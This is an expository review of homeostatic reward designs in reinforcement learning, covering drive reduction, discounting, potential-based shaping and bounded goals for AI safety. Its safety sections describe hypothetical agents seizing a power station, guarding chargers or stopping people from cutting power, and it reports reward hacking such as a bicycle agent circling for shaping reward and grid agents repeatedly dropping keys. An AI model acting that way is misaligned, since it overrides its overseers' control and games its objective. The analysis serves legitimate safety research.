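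van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, show how this rule relates to drive reduction. For a squared drive, a shortfall x and an outcome of size k, the exact reward is

x² − (x − k)² = 2xk − k²

The term 2xk is need times size, multiplied by a constant. The simple rule keeps this term and drops k². (van Swieten and Bogacz use half the squared shortfall, so both of their terms are half as large.) Multiplying by need is thus a linear approximation, which treats the slope of the drive as constant throughout the meal. Keramati and Gutkin make the same point about their general formula.

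For the 2-unit meal, the rule gives 32, 12 and 4 at shortfalls of 8, 3 and 1, while the exact rewards are 28, 8 and 0, so the rule is always 4 too high. This error is small relative to the reward at a shortfall of 8, but it accounts for the rule's entire estimate at a shortfall of 1.

This error can change an agent's choice. Suppose the animal that is 1 unit short can choose between the meal and a 1-unit snack. The drive-reduction reward is 1 for the snack, which takes the animal exactly to the setpoint, and 0 for the meal. The simple rule assigns 2 to the snack and 4 to the meal, so the animal chooses the meal and eats too much. Because the rule is linear in k, it also produces no risk aversion. And if the multiplier depends only on the need that the outcome serves, unrelated needs don't affect the reward.

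With the exact formula, reward rises with the size of the outcome until the outcome equals the shortfall, then falls, and turns negative once the outcome is more than twice the shortfall. Keramati and Gutkin propose looking for this rise and fall in animals to tell the two rules apart. The exact formula also makes salt aversive to a rat at its setpoint without a negative multiplier, because any added salt raises the drive.

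Both rules make the reward grow with deprivation, so replacing one with the other doesn't prevent the distortions that this growth causes in learned value.

### When a larger reward becomes an error

A meal can earn a reward of 28 for one animal and 8 for a less hungry one. Both rewards are correct measures of the meal's present benefit if it does the hungrier animal that much more good.

This assumes that drive is a fair measure of how bad each state is. If the harm from hunger rose in proportion to the shortfall, the meal would benefit both animals equally, and the squared drive would exaggerate its benefit to the hungrier one. Keramati and Gutkin give a partial reason to trust the squared drive. They propose that drive measures how improbable an internal state is for the species, after evolution has restricted the species to states in which it can survive. A squared drive then means that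 the probability of internal states follows a bell curve around the setpoint. But a rare state isn't necessarily dangerous, so this doesn't show that drive and harm rise at the same rate.

Even with the right drive, a learner can go wrong if it stores the reward and uses it in another state. Suppose an animal eats the 2-unit meal when it is 8 units short and stores a value of 28. It eats a 3-unit meal when it is 3 units short and stores a value of 9. If it doesn't record how hungry it was, it will prefer the smaller meal from then on. Yet the larger meal earns more in both states, 39 against 28 when the animal is 8 units short and 9 against 8 when it is 3 units short.

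A learner can avoid this by storing the size of the outcome instead of the reward. In a simple model by van Swieten and Bogacz, the learner estimates how much an action delivers and multiplies that estimate by its current need when choosing. They designed the model to explain an experiment by Cone and colleagues, who trained animals to expect salt after a cue. Animals that had learned while short of sodium showed a dopamine response to the cue if they were still short of it at the test, but not if their sodium was back in balance. The response depended on need at the test, whereas the starlings studied by Kacelnik and colleagues made choices that depended on their need during learning.

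Deprivation can still affect this model because the learner's need also controls how fast it learns. The prediction error is proportional to need, and the update multiplies that error by need again. In the simulations, need was 2 in the depleted state and 0.2 near balance, so by this rule the depleted learner closes the gap between its estimate and the true size 100 times as fast. After equal but brief training, it has a higher estimate for the same amount of salt than the learner near balance. With enough experience, the two estimates converge.

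To account for overshoot as well, the learner has to estimate an outcome's benefit (2xk) and drawback (k²) separately. van Swieten and Bogacz simulated such a learner over 150 trials. It found the correct values when its need varied randomly between trials. When its need stayed constant, it learned more about the benefit if that need was high and more about the drawback if it was low.

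## Homeostatic reward designs in artificial agents

To get an artificial agent to look after its own needs, a designer can penalise the drive at every step or base the reward only on changes in the drive, as the drive-reduction reward does. The designer can also weight the agent's rewards by its current needs, or reward whatever makes it more likely to survive.

### Four ways to score a need

| Design | What the agent senses | What earns the score | What the agent learns to predict |
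|---|---|---|---|
| Level penalty | Its present deficits | The drive after every step, as a negative reward | Total future drive |
| Change reward | Its present deficits | The drive before a step minus the drive after it | Total future relief, less any rises in drive |
| Need-weighted reward | Its needs and what it receives | What it receives, multiplied by the priority of the need | Total future reward at changing priorities |
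| Survival reward | Whatever affects its chance of dying | Its chance of surviving | How likely it is to stay alive |

Suppose the cleaning robot charges from 40 to 60 percent, waits for one step and then drains back to 40. If its drive is the gap between its charge and a full battery, a level penalty gives rewards of −40, −40 and −60 for the three steps. A change reward gives 20, 0 and −20, which add up to zero because the robot ends at the charge it started with. A need-weighted reward might multiply the charge received by the need, which is 0.6 at the start. This gives 12, 0 and 0, so the total is 12 even though the robot has lost the charge it gained.

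Konidaris and Barto proposed an early weighted design in 2006. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes that design's reward as a weighted sum of "drives". Each drive ranged from 0 for a completely unmet need to 1 for a satisfied one, the reverse of drive as defined here. The weights changed over time and gave priority to resources that were hard to reach. The agent also received a constant penalty on each move for every need it wasn't serving.

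Laurencon and colleagues leave priorities among resources out of the reward, because an agent can learn by exploring how hard each one is to find. If water is far away, the agent's learned values already favour setting off early. Giving water extra weight in the reward may then count its scarcity twice.

Survival rewards are closely related to level penalties. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) mentions a design by Naoto Yoshida that maximises the probability of surviving many steps, which is the product of the chances of surviving each step. If the drive in each state is minus the logarithm of the chance of surviving one step there, adding drives is equivalent to multiplying chances. Over ten steps, a 99 percent chance of surviving each step gives a total drive of about 0.10 and a 90 percent chance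 of surviving them all, while a 90 percent chance at each step gives a total drive of about 1.05 and a 35 percent chance of surviving them all.

A drive of this kind has a clear justification if survival is the aim, whereas the squared drive only assumes that harm grows with the square of the deficit. For a fixed sequence of states, the drive matches the chance of survival exactly. When the sequence is random, the choices that minimize the average drive can differ from those that maximize the chance of survival.

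### When level and change agree

Keramati and Gutkin's proof that the change reward minimises discounted drive rests on an exact relation, which holds for an agent that never dies:

discounted sum of change rewards = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of later drives

The agent can't alter its starting drive, so both designs rank its options in the same order. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot starts with a drive of 60. If it charges fully on the first step and stays full, its return from change rewards is 60. If it waits one step and then charges, the return is 0.9 × 60, or 54. The formula also gives 54, because waiting adds one step at a drive of 60, which reduces the return by 0.1 × 60, or 6.

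Without discounting, both plans would return 60, so the robot would have no reason to hurry. Laurencon and colleagues derive the continuous-time version of the formula, in which the natural logarithm of γ replaces −(1 − γ).

The two designs can favor different actions if the agent can die. Suppose a robot can hold its drive at 10 forever or shut down permanently, which raises its drive to 100 and ends the run. Under a level penalty with γ at 0.99, staying alive gives −10 per step, for a discounted total of −1,000. Shutting down gives −100 once, so it yields the higher return. Under a change reward, staying at 10 gives 0 and shutting down gives −90, so staying alive yields the higher return.

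The change reward protects the robot because its total is calculated as if the final drive lasted forever. A designer who uses a level penalty has to add a separate penalty for the final drive. However, the change reward doesn't make a longer life valuable in itself, because a robot that is exactly at its setpoint when a run ends loses no reward.

### Agents in continuous time

In Keramati and Gutkin's original model, the body changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reaches its setpoint can stop there. In the 2021 paper by Laurencon and colleagues, the body drifts away from its setpoints even when the agent does nothing. The agent lives in a closed two-dimensional area with four resources at fixed points. It can walk, run, turn, consume a resource or sleep, and it suffers from muscle fatigue and lack of sleep.

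The agent senses its deficits and its surroundings. It is given its drive function but must learn to predict how its body and surroundings will change, which it does with a neural network. A second network estimates its total discounted future drive. Apart from occasional random actions, the agent picks the action with the lowest predicted combination of drive at the next moment and growth in future drive. The algorithm therefore scores the level of drive directly, although the paper also proves an equivalence with rewarding changes in drive.

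After training, the estimated future drive was lowest near whichever resource the agent lacked, which shows that the agent had learned where to go for each need. The paper doesn't compare the agent with one of another design or measure how long it survives.

The 2024 version by Laurencon and colleagues has two resources, with setpoints of 1 and 2. The researchers ran it for 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 14,000 iterations. In the shortest run, the agent was only beginning to reach the first setpoint, and by 8,000 iterations it was approaching the second. After iteration 3,000, neither resource fell below 1, but this is a weak standard for the second resource because 1 is half its setpoint. The researchers again did not compare the agent with another design.

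Laurencon and colleagues cite a comparison by Yoshida's group in which a simple reward for capturing food failed to produce homeostasis. This is probably because rewarding every meal gives an agent no reason to stop eating at its setpoint.

### Learning to walk and feed

In more demanding experiments, the agent must learn how to move as well as what to eat. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. Its walled arena held ten red and ten blue food balls, and each colour supplied a different nutrient. A neural network received the robot's posture and joint movements, the direction and distance of nearby food, and the levels of both nutrients. Twenty times a second, it set how hard to turn each joint.

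Both nutrients had a setpoint of 0. Each level fell by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball raised the matching nutrient by 0.1. A run ended if either level left the range from −1 to 1, or after 60,000 steps. The reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the setpoints, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort. Before penalties, eating a red ball gave a reward of 9 if the robot's red nutrient level was 0.5 below the setpoint, 1 if it was 0.1 below, and −1 if it was exactly at the setpoint.

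The robot received no direct reward for walking, but it learned to walk because it had to reach food. Training took 500 rounds of up to 300,000 steps each.

Yoshida and colleagues mainly compared three simulated metabolisms with the same reward. Biologists test how animals balance nutrients by offering them a single food with the wrong balance and recording how much they eat. Some animals get as close as they can to their ideal intake of both nutrients. Others eat until the excess of one equals the shortage of the other, and some regulate one nutrient and ignore the second. Biologists had found all three patterns in locusts, and Yoshida and colleagues reproduced them by changing how the simulated body used nutrients. For the second pattern, for example, they let a surplus of one nutrient make up for a shortage of the other.

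They then returned to the first metabolism and gave the blue nutrient 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times as much weight in the drive as the red. As the ratio rose, the robots regulated red less closely and their behaviour moved towards the third pattern. At 16 to 1, relieving a deficit of 0.5 with one ball earned a reward of about 1.1 for red and 16.9 for blue. A designer can therefore use the weights to control which need an agent neglects.

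The researchers ran each feeding test 20 times per food mixture, for 8,000 steps each time, and averaged results only from robots that survived to the end. When comparing weights, they also left out conditions with too few survivors.

Learned behaviour can outlast the conditions that made it useful. In the feeding tests, red and blue balls contained the same mixture of nutrients. When that mixture was mostly the red nutrient, robots with the first metabolism took in more red than the theory predicted. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that robots short of the blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls out of habit from training. The reward formula was still accurate, but the network no longer learned from it during the tests. Continued learning might have corrected the habit if the robot lived long enough.

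Another design uses a separate learner for each need, and the learners compete to choose the next action. A 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues describes this work by Dulberg and colleagues, whose results suggest that separate learners make learning more efficient in complex environments. The review also cites homeostatic learning in a physical robot.

### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

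A designer can also include another agent's needs in the drive. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether this would lead one agent to feed another. In their simplest environment, one agent has food and its partner can't reach any. At each step, the first agent either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy turns low with probability 0.1 per step unless the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

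The researchers compared four versions of the agent with food. One considered only its own energy. Another could also see its partner's energy, but its drive didn't depend on it. A third couldn't see its partner's energy, but its drive included it:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The fourth had both the sight and the coupling. All four earned change rewards.

Drive in this environment is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If only the partner is low, passing food reduces the coupled drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47. The risk that the giver's own energy will drop adds only about 0.29 on average, so passing still reduces the drive overall. If both are low, eating reduces the drive twice as much as passing.

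Agents without coupling rarely passed food, even when they could see that their partner needed it. Coupled agents kept both themselves and their partners alive for long periods. They passed food often when they couldn't see their partner's energy, and more selectively, when that energy was low, if they could see it.

The second environment was a row of five positions, with food at one end and the trapped partner at the other. Energy was continuous and fell by 0.003 per step, and the run ended if either agent's energy moved more than 1 from its setpoint. This time the agents had to infer their partner's energy from an outward "expression", a list of five numbers. The same fixed network generated expressions for both agents. The helper could sense its own energy, so it learned to infer energy from its own expressions and applied what it learned to its partner's.

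With this learned reading, agents that only observed their partner kept the pair alive for an average of 342 to 356 steps over 20 training runs. A partner that starts at its setpoint and gets no food lasts about 333 steps. Coupled agents averaged 2,147 steps without a separate view of their partner's state and 2,625 to 2,812 with one. Coupling clearly helped, but the extra benefit of observation is less certain because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap.

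Uncoupled agents failed to help even though their partner's death also ended their own run. The change reward may explain this, because an agent near its setpoint would receive almost no reward for staying alive there and so loses little when the run ends.

In a third environment, both agents could move around a two-dimensional field, and either could have an accident that left it immobile until the other fed it. Helping again emerged only with coupling. In one recorded run, an agent fetched food for its immobile partner.

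Agents that can't see the need they are rewarded for relieving have the same problem as the cleaning robot that ignores its battery level. They learn that passing food is worthwhile on average, but they don't learn when to pass it. In the five-position environment, such agents fed their partners at many different energy levels, and the partners' drive varied widely.

However, agents could help without accurately reading the other's need. When Yoshida and Man left the reading network untrained, coupled agents still kept the pair alive for an average of 1,125 to 1,628 steps. Feeding another agent is therefore weak evidence of having read its need accurately.

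### Setpoints for stress and uncertainty

Recent designs apply setpoints to measures of the learning process itself. In *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, Tiwari (2025) gives an agent levels of "stress", "curiosity" and "confidence". Stress is a running average of unexpectedly bad outcomes. Curiosity tracks errors in predicting the environment, and confidence is high when the agent's value estimates are steady.

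The deficit is half the squared distance of these levels from their setpoints. The agent's reward is an ordinary task reward, not a reduction in this deficit, and the levels adjust how the agent learns from it. Stress can raise the learning rate up to six times its normal value. When curiosity falls below its setpoint, the agent acts more randomly, and when confidence is high, it changes its policy more cautiously. Such an agent can't earn reward by relieving its stress, but stress still affects how much each reward changes its behaviour.

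Tiwari tested the method on a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. After 500 episodes, Tiwari raised gravity from 9.8 to 30 and doubled the pole's mass. Tiwari's agent recovered in 45 episodes and succeeded 76.5 percent of the time over five training runs. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, never recovered and succeeded 18.6 percent of the time. PPO with a bonus for novelty took more than 800 episodes to recover and succeeded 25.1 percent of the time.

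These numbers provide little evidence about setpoints. By the time gravity changed, the learning rate of plain PPO had decayed to 0.00001, while stress raised the new agent's rate to about 0.0018, which is 180 times as high. A baseline with a constant learning rate might therefore have recovered too. The recovery time of more than 800 episodes is also hard to interpret, because each experiment lasted 1,000 episodes and only 500 remained after the change. After the agent recovered, stress settled at about 4 instead of returning to zero, which kept the learning rate close to its maximum.

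*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review, proposes an agent whose internal variables include energy, heat, mechanical strain and uncertainty. Each variable has a preferred range instead of a single setpoint. The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ times a penalty for leaving these ranges, where λ sets the importance of internal stability.

Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting an internal cost from the task reward may prevent success at a task from compensating for severe internal instability. Subtraction alone can't guarantee this. If the weight λ is 1, a task reward of 10 still outweighs an internal cost of 8. The cost must rise steeply enough with instability to exceed any task reward the agent could gain by causing it.

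The review also leaves open how a deficit should affect exploration. A deficit could make an agent more cautious or make it search more widely. Caution suits a robot that knows where its charger is, but a robot that has never found one needs to search more widely.

### The safety case for bounded goals

Some researchers think setpoints could make powerful agents safer. An agent rewarded for getting as much as possible of something always has a reason to get more, while an agent rewarded for having a certain amount has less reason to go to extremes once it has enough. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* traces this argument back to at least 2017 and builds on earlier posts about homeostatic goals and agents that people can interrupt.

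A robot with a battery at 98 percent and a drive of 2 can earn at most 2 points of immediate relief from any plan. If seizing a power station carries a 5 percent chance of a shutdown that raises its drive to 100, the expected loss is about 4.9 points, so the attempt isn't worth it. A robot that earns a point for every unit of energy it controls might gain a million points from the same plan, so the risk would hardly matter.

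*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) sets out this argument and tests agents in small grid worlds, where they look for food and water, and sometimes for gold and silver. The agent can sense its food and water levels and loses points if either is too low or too high, so an agent that eats as much as it can will fail. The agent also has to balance its needs, because food doesn't make up for thirst. In another test, food grows back more slowly as it becomes scarce and never returns if the agent eats it all.

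Pihlakas argues that bounded goals lower the stakes of optimisation and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. They may also lessen the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For goals without a natural limit, such as collecting gold, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, so that each additional coin adds less to the score than the one before.

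In follow-up work, *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on simple, long-running tasks that required them to keep one or more quantities near a target or balance several unlimited goals. In a related post, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that the models sometimes ignored the targets and maximised without limit. Many people assume language models are less prone to such runaway optimisation because they are trained to predict text. The authors say the failures systematically resembled runaway optimisation, so the models weren't merely losing track of the context.

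This result shows that existing models can fail to keep to a bounded target, which supports the concern about unlimited maximisation. It does not show whether the proposed remedy, training on a bounded reward, makes an agent's behaviour moderate.

### Can an agent ever have enough?

The most important objection to homeostatic rewards is that protecting a setpoint can be an unlimited task. A robot with a full battery could still lose power tomorrow, so it might store spare batteries, guard the charging dock or try to stop people from switching off the electricity. Each measure makes a future deficit slightly less likely.

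Suppose the robot would lose 100 points in a power failure, and the chance of one is 1 percent, so its expected loss is 1 point. If each new safeguard halves the remaining risk, the first is worth 0.5 points, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. The total can never exceed 1 point, but another safeguard always adds something, so the robot never has a reason to stop if there is no penalty for adding them. With a penalty of 0.1 points per safeguard, it stops after three.

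A bounded drive therefore limits how much reward the robot can gain, but it limits what the robot does only if effort and side effects reduce that reward. The four-legged robots received a small penalty for effort, which would discourage endless work of this kind but not a low-effort action that harmed someone else.

Defenders of bounded goals can reply that a well-designed agent has many goals, and that walls and spare batteries should also have diminishing returns. Excessive guarding would then take resources from things the agent needs more. This is a good answer if the designer has included everything that guarding might damage. It is much weaker when the agent has resources to spare or can build another system to do the guarding. Holding the agent responsible for that system's actions will restrain it only if the responsibility affects its reward.

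A squared drive around a single setpoint gives an agent an incentive to correct even tiny deviations. If the setpoint is replaced with a preferred range, the agent has no present deficit anywhere inside the range and can leave small changes alone. But it may still have an incentive to make sure it stays inside the range in future.

Combining bounded needs with an unlimited goal creates another difficulty. If each coin earns one point, enough coins will outweigh any fixed penalty for hunger. Pihlakas discusses giving safety goals priority until they reach a threshold, or making their weight grow exponentially as deviations increase. But strict priority could make excessive guarding worse. If the agent must first reach a set level of certainty that its battery will never run out, it may spend all its time on safeguards and never get to its task.

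Pihlakas also says that specification gaming, in which an agent follows the letter of its instructions but not their purpose, "should not be possible" in these environments, because they score several goals with diminishing returns. Such scoring discourages an agent from pursuing one measured quantity at the expense of the others. But it can't protect anything the designer failed to measure, and in Metoyer's experiments a bounded reward failed to protect the task.

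## Cycles of need and relief: when they cancel and when they pay

If hunger makes a meal more rewarding, an agent rewarded for relief might gain by starving itself before eating. With the squared drive, a 2-unit meal gives a reward of 8 to an animal 3 units short and 28 to one 8 units short, so going hungry more than triples the reward for the same food. Whether the agent gains overall depends on how the reward signal scores the time spent getting hungry.

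### Why a full cycle earns nothing

If the animal waits until its shortfall has grown from 3 to 8, its drive rises from 9 to 64, which gives a drive-reduction reward of −55. This loss is almost twice the reward a 2-unit meal would then bring. To get down to a shortfall of 1, the animal now has to eat 7 units of food instead of 2. Eating them gives a reward of 63, so the total reward for waiting and eating is 8, the same as for eating 2 units at the start.

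The same thing happens with any drive. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on up to the last step, T. The total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The sum of rewards telescopes, because every drive level between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If drive ends where it began, the total reward is zero, however high drive rose in between. This agrees with Fehige's principle that nobody gains from acquiring a want and then satisfying it.

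The total reward from relief also can't exceed the starting drive, D₀, because drive can't fall below zero. Metoyer's software agents start each run with three needs at 0.5, which gives a squared drive of 0.75, so no sequence of actions can bring them a total relief reward above 0.75 in one run. Metoyer proves that the limit also holds with discounting.

But when the total reward depends only on the deficit at the start and the end, what happens in between doesn't change it, so a robot that doesn't discount future rewards has no reason to hurry to its dock.

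### What discounting adds

Keramati and Gutkin argue that an agent needs discounting to avoid this indifference. Suppose an animal with a drive of 9 can reach its setpoint in two steps, either by a safe path that takes its drive from 9 to 4 to 0 or by a dangerous one that takes it from 9 to 100 to 0. Without discounting, both paths give a total reward of 9. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the safe path gives 5 + 0.9 × 4, or 8.6, and the dangerous path gives −91 + 0.9 × 100, or −1.

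Keramati and Gutkin's relation between change rewards and future drive shows that this holds in general. To derive it, write out the discounted rewards and collect the terms for each drive:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …
= D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The drives no longer cancel completely. D₁ appears as −D₁ in the first reward and as +γD₁ in the second, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁, and each later drive leaves a similar remainder. Lower future drive therefore raises the total when γ is below 1, but makes no difference when γ is 1.

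Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint. Metoyer's version allows a run to stop anywhere and includes an extra term, which counts the final drive as if it lasted forever. At γ = 0.99, this gives the final drive 100 times the weight it would have as a single step along the way. A robot on a fixed schedule therefore still has a strong incentive to be fully charged at the end, even if that means having less charge during the day. In an endless run, the extra term shrinks to zero as long as drive is bounded.

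Keramati and Gutkin offer the theorem as a reason why animals discount the future. They compare drive to height on an hour-long hill walk between a drop-off point and a pick-up point. A walker who gives more weight to height in the near future will go down early and stay at the bottom for as long as possible. They write that if every moment counts equally, the summed height depends only on the two end points.

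Without discounting (γ = 1), rewards for changes in drive add up to the same total on any two paths that start and end at the same levels of drive, so an agent that learns from them can't tell a safe path from a dangerous one. An agent penalized for its level of drive can, because a path that keeps drive high for longer brings a larger total penalty, with or without discounting. The argument therefore shows why an agent rewarded for *changes* in drive has to discount. It is weaker as an explanation of why animals discount, because their brains might not use that kind of reward.

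A non-discounting agent ignores deprivation from which it is certain to recover, but it still avoids some dangers. If the dangerous path has a 1 percent chance of leaving the agent stuck at a drive of 100, the path's expected reward falls from 9 to 8, and the agent takes the safe path.

Keramati and Gutkin also write that their results hold for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on later rewards falls quickly at first and then more slowly. That is too strong for the equivalence between maximising reward and minimising drive. Suppose rewards at successive steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the animal starts with a drive of 10. One path takes it to drives of 2, 0 and 0, and another to 0, 5 and 0. The first earns 9 and the second about 9.17, so the animal prefers the second. But when the same weights are applied to drive, the first path has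 the lower total, 2 compared with 2.5. With any steadily falling weights, time away from the setpoint still reduces total reward, but only exponential discounting guarantees that the path with the most reward also has the least total drive.

Discounting also affects the order in which an agent takes relief and deprivation. With γ at 0.9, an agent whose drive falls from 5 to 1 and then returns to 5 earns a total reward of 4 − 3.6, or 0.4. If its drive rises from 5 to 9 and then returns to 5, it earns −0.4. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that an animal offered one outcome that lowers its drive and another that raises it will take the relief first. A hungry agent can gain a small net reward from a cycle that begins with a meal, but it would do better to stay fed, since going from 5 to 1 and remaining there earns 4.

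### The bicycle that rode in circles

Computer scientists ran into the problem of cycles when they used *shaping*, which means giving a learner extra rewards for progress towards a goal that is too far away to reach by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used it to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

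If the agent earned one point for each metre of progress, it would earn about 60 points a lap by riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres. After 17 laps it would have more points for progress than it could get by riding straight to the goal.

Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a row of four places, with the goal beyond the last. Each step earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, for a total of 1. Without discounting or a time limit, the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

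The repair is to charge 3 for each step back. Going forward and back then costs 2, just as it did before the designer added the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer assigns a number Φ, the *potential*, to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

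to the ordinary reward. This is *potential-based shaping*, and it can't change which policy is best.

The proof is another telescoping sum. From a starting state with potential Φ₀, the discounted shaping rewards are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

This time every potential after the first cancels, because each reward already includes the right discount. Shaping therefore changes the return by the same amount whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This requires the run to go on forever or end in a state whose potential is zero. Otherwise, the last potential does not cancel.

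Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any extra reward without this form makes a worse policy look best in some environment. Such a reward can still be harmless in others. For example, a bonus for riding a bicycle towards the goal is safe on a one-way street, where the bicycle can't turn back.

### What remains after the shaping

In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues note that the homeostatic reward is related to shaping. If the potential is minus the drive, the shaping reward is D − γD′, where D is the drive before a step and D′ the drive after it. The drive-reduction reward differs from this only by a missing γ, and we can write it as

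D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The first part is pure shaping, so it can't affect which policy is best. The second part, a penalty on the level of drive, alone determines how policies rank. At γ = 0.99, this penalty is one hundredth of the drive.

The cleaning robot receives a reward of 20 for charging from 40 to 60 percent, which reduces its deficit from 60 to 40. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping part of this reward is 60 − 0.99 × 40, or 20.4, and the level penalty is −0.4. Shaping doesn't change how policies rank, so the large reward for docking gives almost no information about how docking compares with other policies over the long run.

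*"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) describes a reading of Keramati and Gutkin's theory in which the environment supplies no reward and evolution provides only a shaping function. If that function were exactly D − γD′, every policy would earn the same total, and the animal would have no reason to prefer eating to starving. The theory avoids this by leaving γ out of its reward.

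If shaping doesn't affect the ranking, it can only help by changing how the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with each stored value raised by the potential of its state. So a robot that learns from drive reduction and starts with stored values of zero behaves like one that receives only the small level penalty and starts with a stored value of −D for every action in a state with drive D.

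That starting value has a simple meaning. If drive stayed at D forever, the level penalties would add up to

(1 − γ) × D × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = D

Rewards for relief are thus equivalent to an initial guess that the agent's condition will never change, which experience then corrects. For a hungry agent with food nearby, this guess makes the starting values too low. Wiewiora warns that when stored values start below the true ones, the time a learner needs to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

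In at least one comparison, though, agents learned best from rewards based on the change in drive. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, trained simulated bodies with continuous control of their movements and tested several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies. The immediate feedback may have helped, since a single bite produces a visible reward. This reward could also have an advantage when runs end early, because it penalizes the agent in full for its final drive.

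Shorter time steps widen the gap between the level penalty and the relief. If a designer divides each step into ten and keeps the same discounting per second, γ rises from 0.99 to about 0.999. The level penalty falls to a thousandth of the drive per step, while a bite that takes one step still brings its full relief. Laurencon and colleagues avoided Q-learning for their continuous-time agent because it isn't robust with small time steps.

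The leftover penalty matters most when a designer adds drive reduction to a task reward and assumes it is harmless shaping. Suppose the robot can either clean indefinitely with its drive held at 60, for 0.5 points per step, or sit at the dock with a full battery. With γ at 0.99, cleaning has a discounted total of 50 points and relief gives 60, so the robot stays at the dock. If the designer uses D − γD′ instead, the robot gets the 60 points either way, so it cleans to earn the additional 50. A designer who wants the robot to protect its battery can then add a penalty on the drive level and choose its weight.

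### One cycle under two kinds of scoring

Suppose an agent's drive rises from 1 to 9 in one step and returns to 1 in the next, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The drive-reduction reward is −8 for the first step and 8 for the second. Discounting reduces the second reward to 7.2, so the total reward for the cycle is −0.8. Under *one-sided scoring*, which rewards relief but does not penalize the rise in drive that made it possible, the first step's reward is 0 and the total is 7.2.

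| | Drive stays at 1 for two steps | Drive rises to 9 and returns to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping part | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Level penalty | −0.19 | −0.99 |
| Full drive-reduction reward | 0 | −0.80 |
| One-sided scoring | 0 | 7.20 |

The shaping part is the same in both columns, as the theorem requires, so the whole difference of 0.8 comes from the level penalty. If the agent repeats the cycle forever, its return is about −4.2 under the full reward and about 37.9 under one-sided scoring. Under the full reward, its return could never exceed 1, which is its starting drive.

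The full reward discourages the cycle only slightly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, the cycle's discounted return is −8 + 7.92 = −0.08. A gauge that overstated the relief by just over 1 percent would make this return positive, whereas at γ = 0.9 the error would have to exceed 11 percent. Agents with a higher γ therefore need a more accurate gauge of their needs.

One-sided scoring can reward neglect even when the agent has no way to speed up its own hunger. Suppose an animal's shortfall grows by 1 at every step and a meal removes all of it. With the squared drive and no discounting, eating at every step gives a reward of 1 per step. Eating every eighth step gives 64 per meal, or 8 per step, so the animal gains by delaying meals. With a linear drive, both schedules give 1 per step. The squared drive helps an agent attend to its most urgent need, but it also rewards the agent for letting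 needs become urgent unless the signal penalizes increases in drive.

### How relief comes to be scored alone

The simplest way to create one-sided scoring by accident is to replace negative rewards with zero, perhaps because punishment seems to discourage exploration. Each reward for relief is still correct, but the cycle from 1 to 9 and back now yields a net positive reward. Restoring the negative rewards fixes this. If their size is the problem, the designer can divide all rewards by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

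Limiting rewards to a range such as −1 to 1, a common way to keep learning stable, can have the same effect. If drive jumps by 8 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next eight, the agent receives −1 for the jump and a total of +8 for the recovery. A symmetrical limit can therefore favour relief when needs arise quickly and fade slowly. Dividing every reward by 8 would keep them all within the range, and the rewards over the cycle would sum to zero.

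A fixed bonus for an event, such as 5 points for docking, does not depend on drive. Metoyer used such a bonus as a control for experiments in which grid-world agents could collect a reward repeatedly by dropping a key and picking it up again. The agent receives the bonus for every repeat, so the total has no limit. Another control gives the bonus for each event only once per episode. This prevents repeated collection, but it suits a subgoal, such as picking up a key, better than a recurring need. A robot that had already received its docking bonus would get no reward for a second charge in the same episode, even if it needed one.

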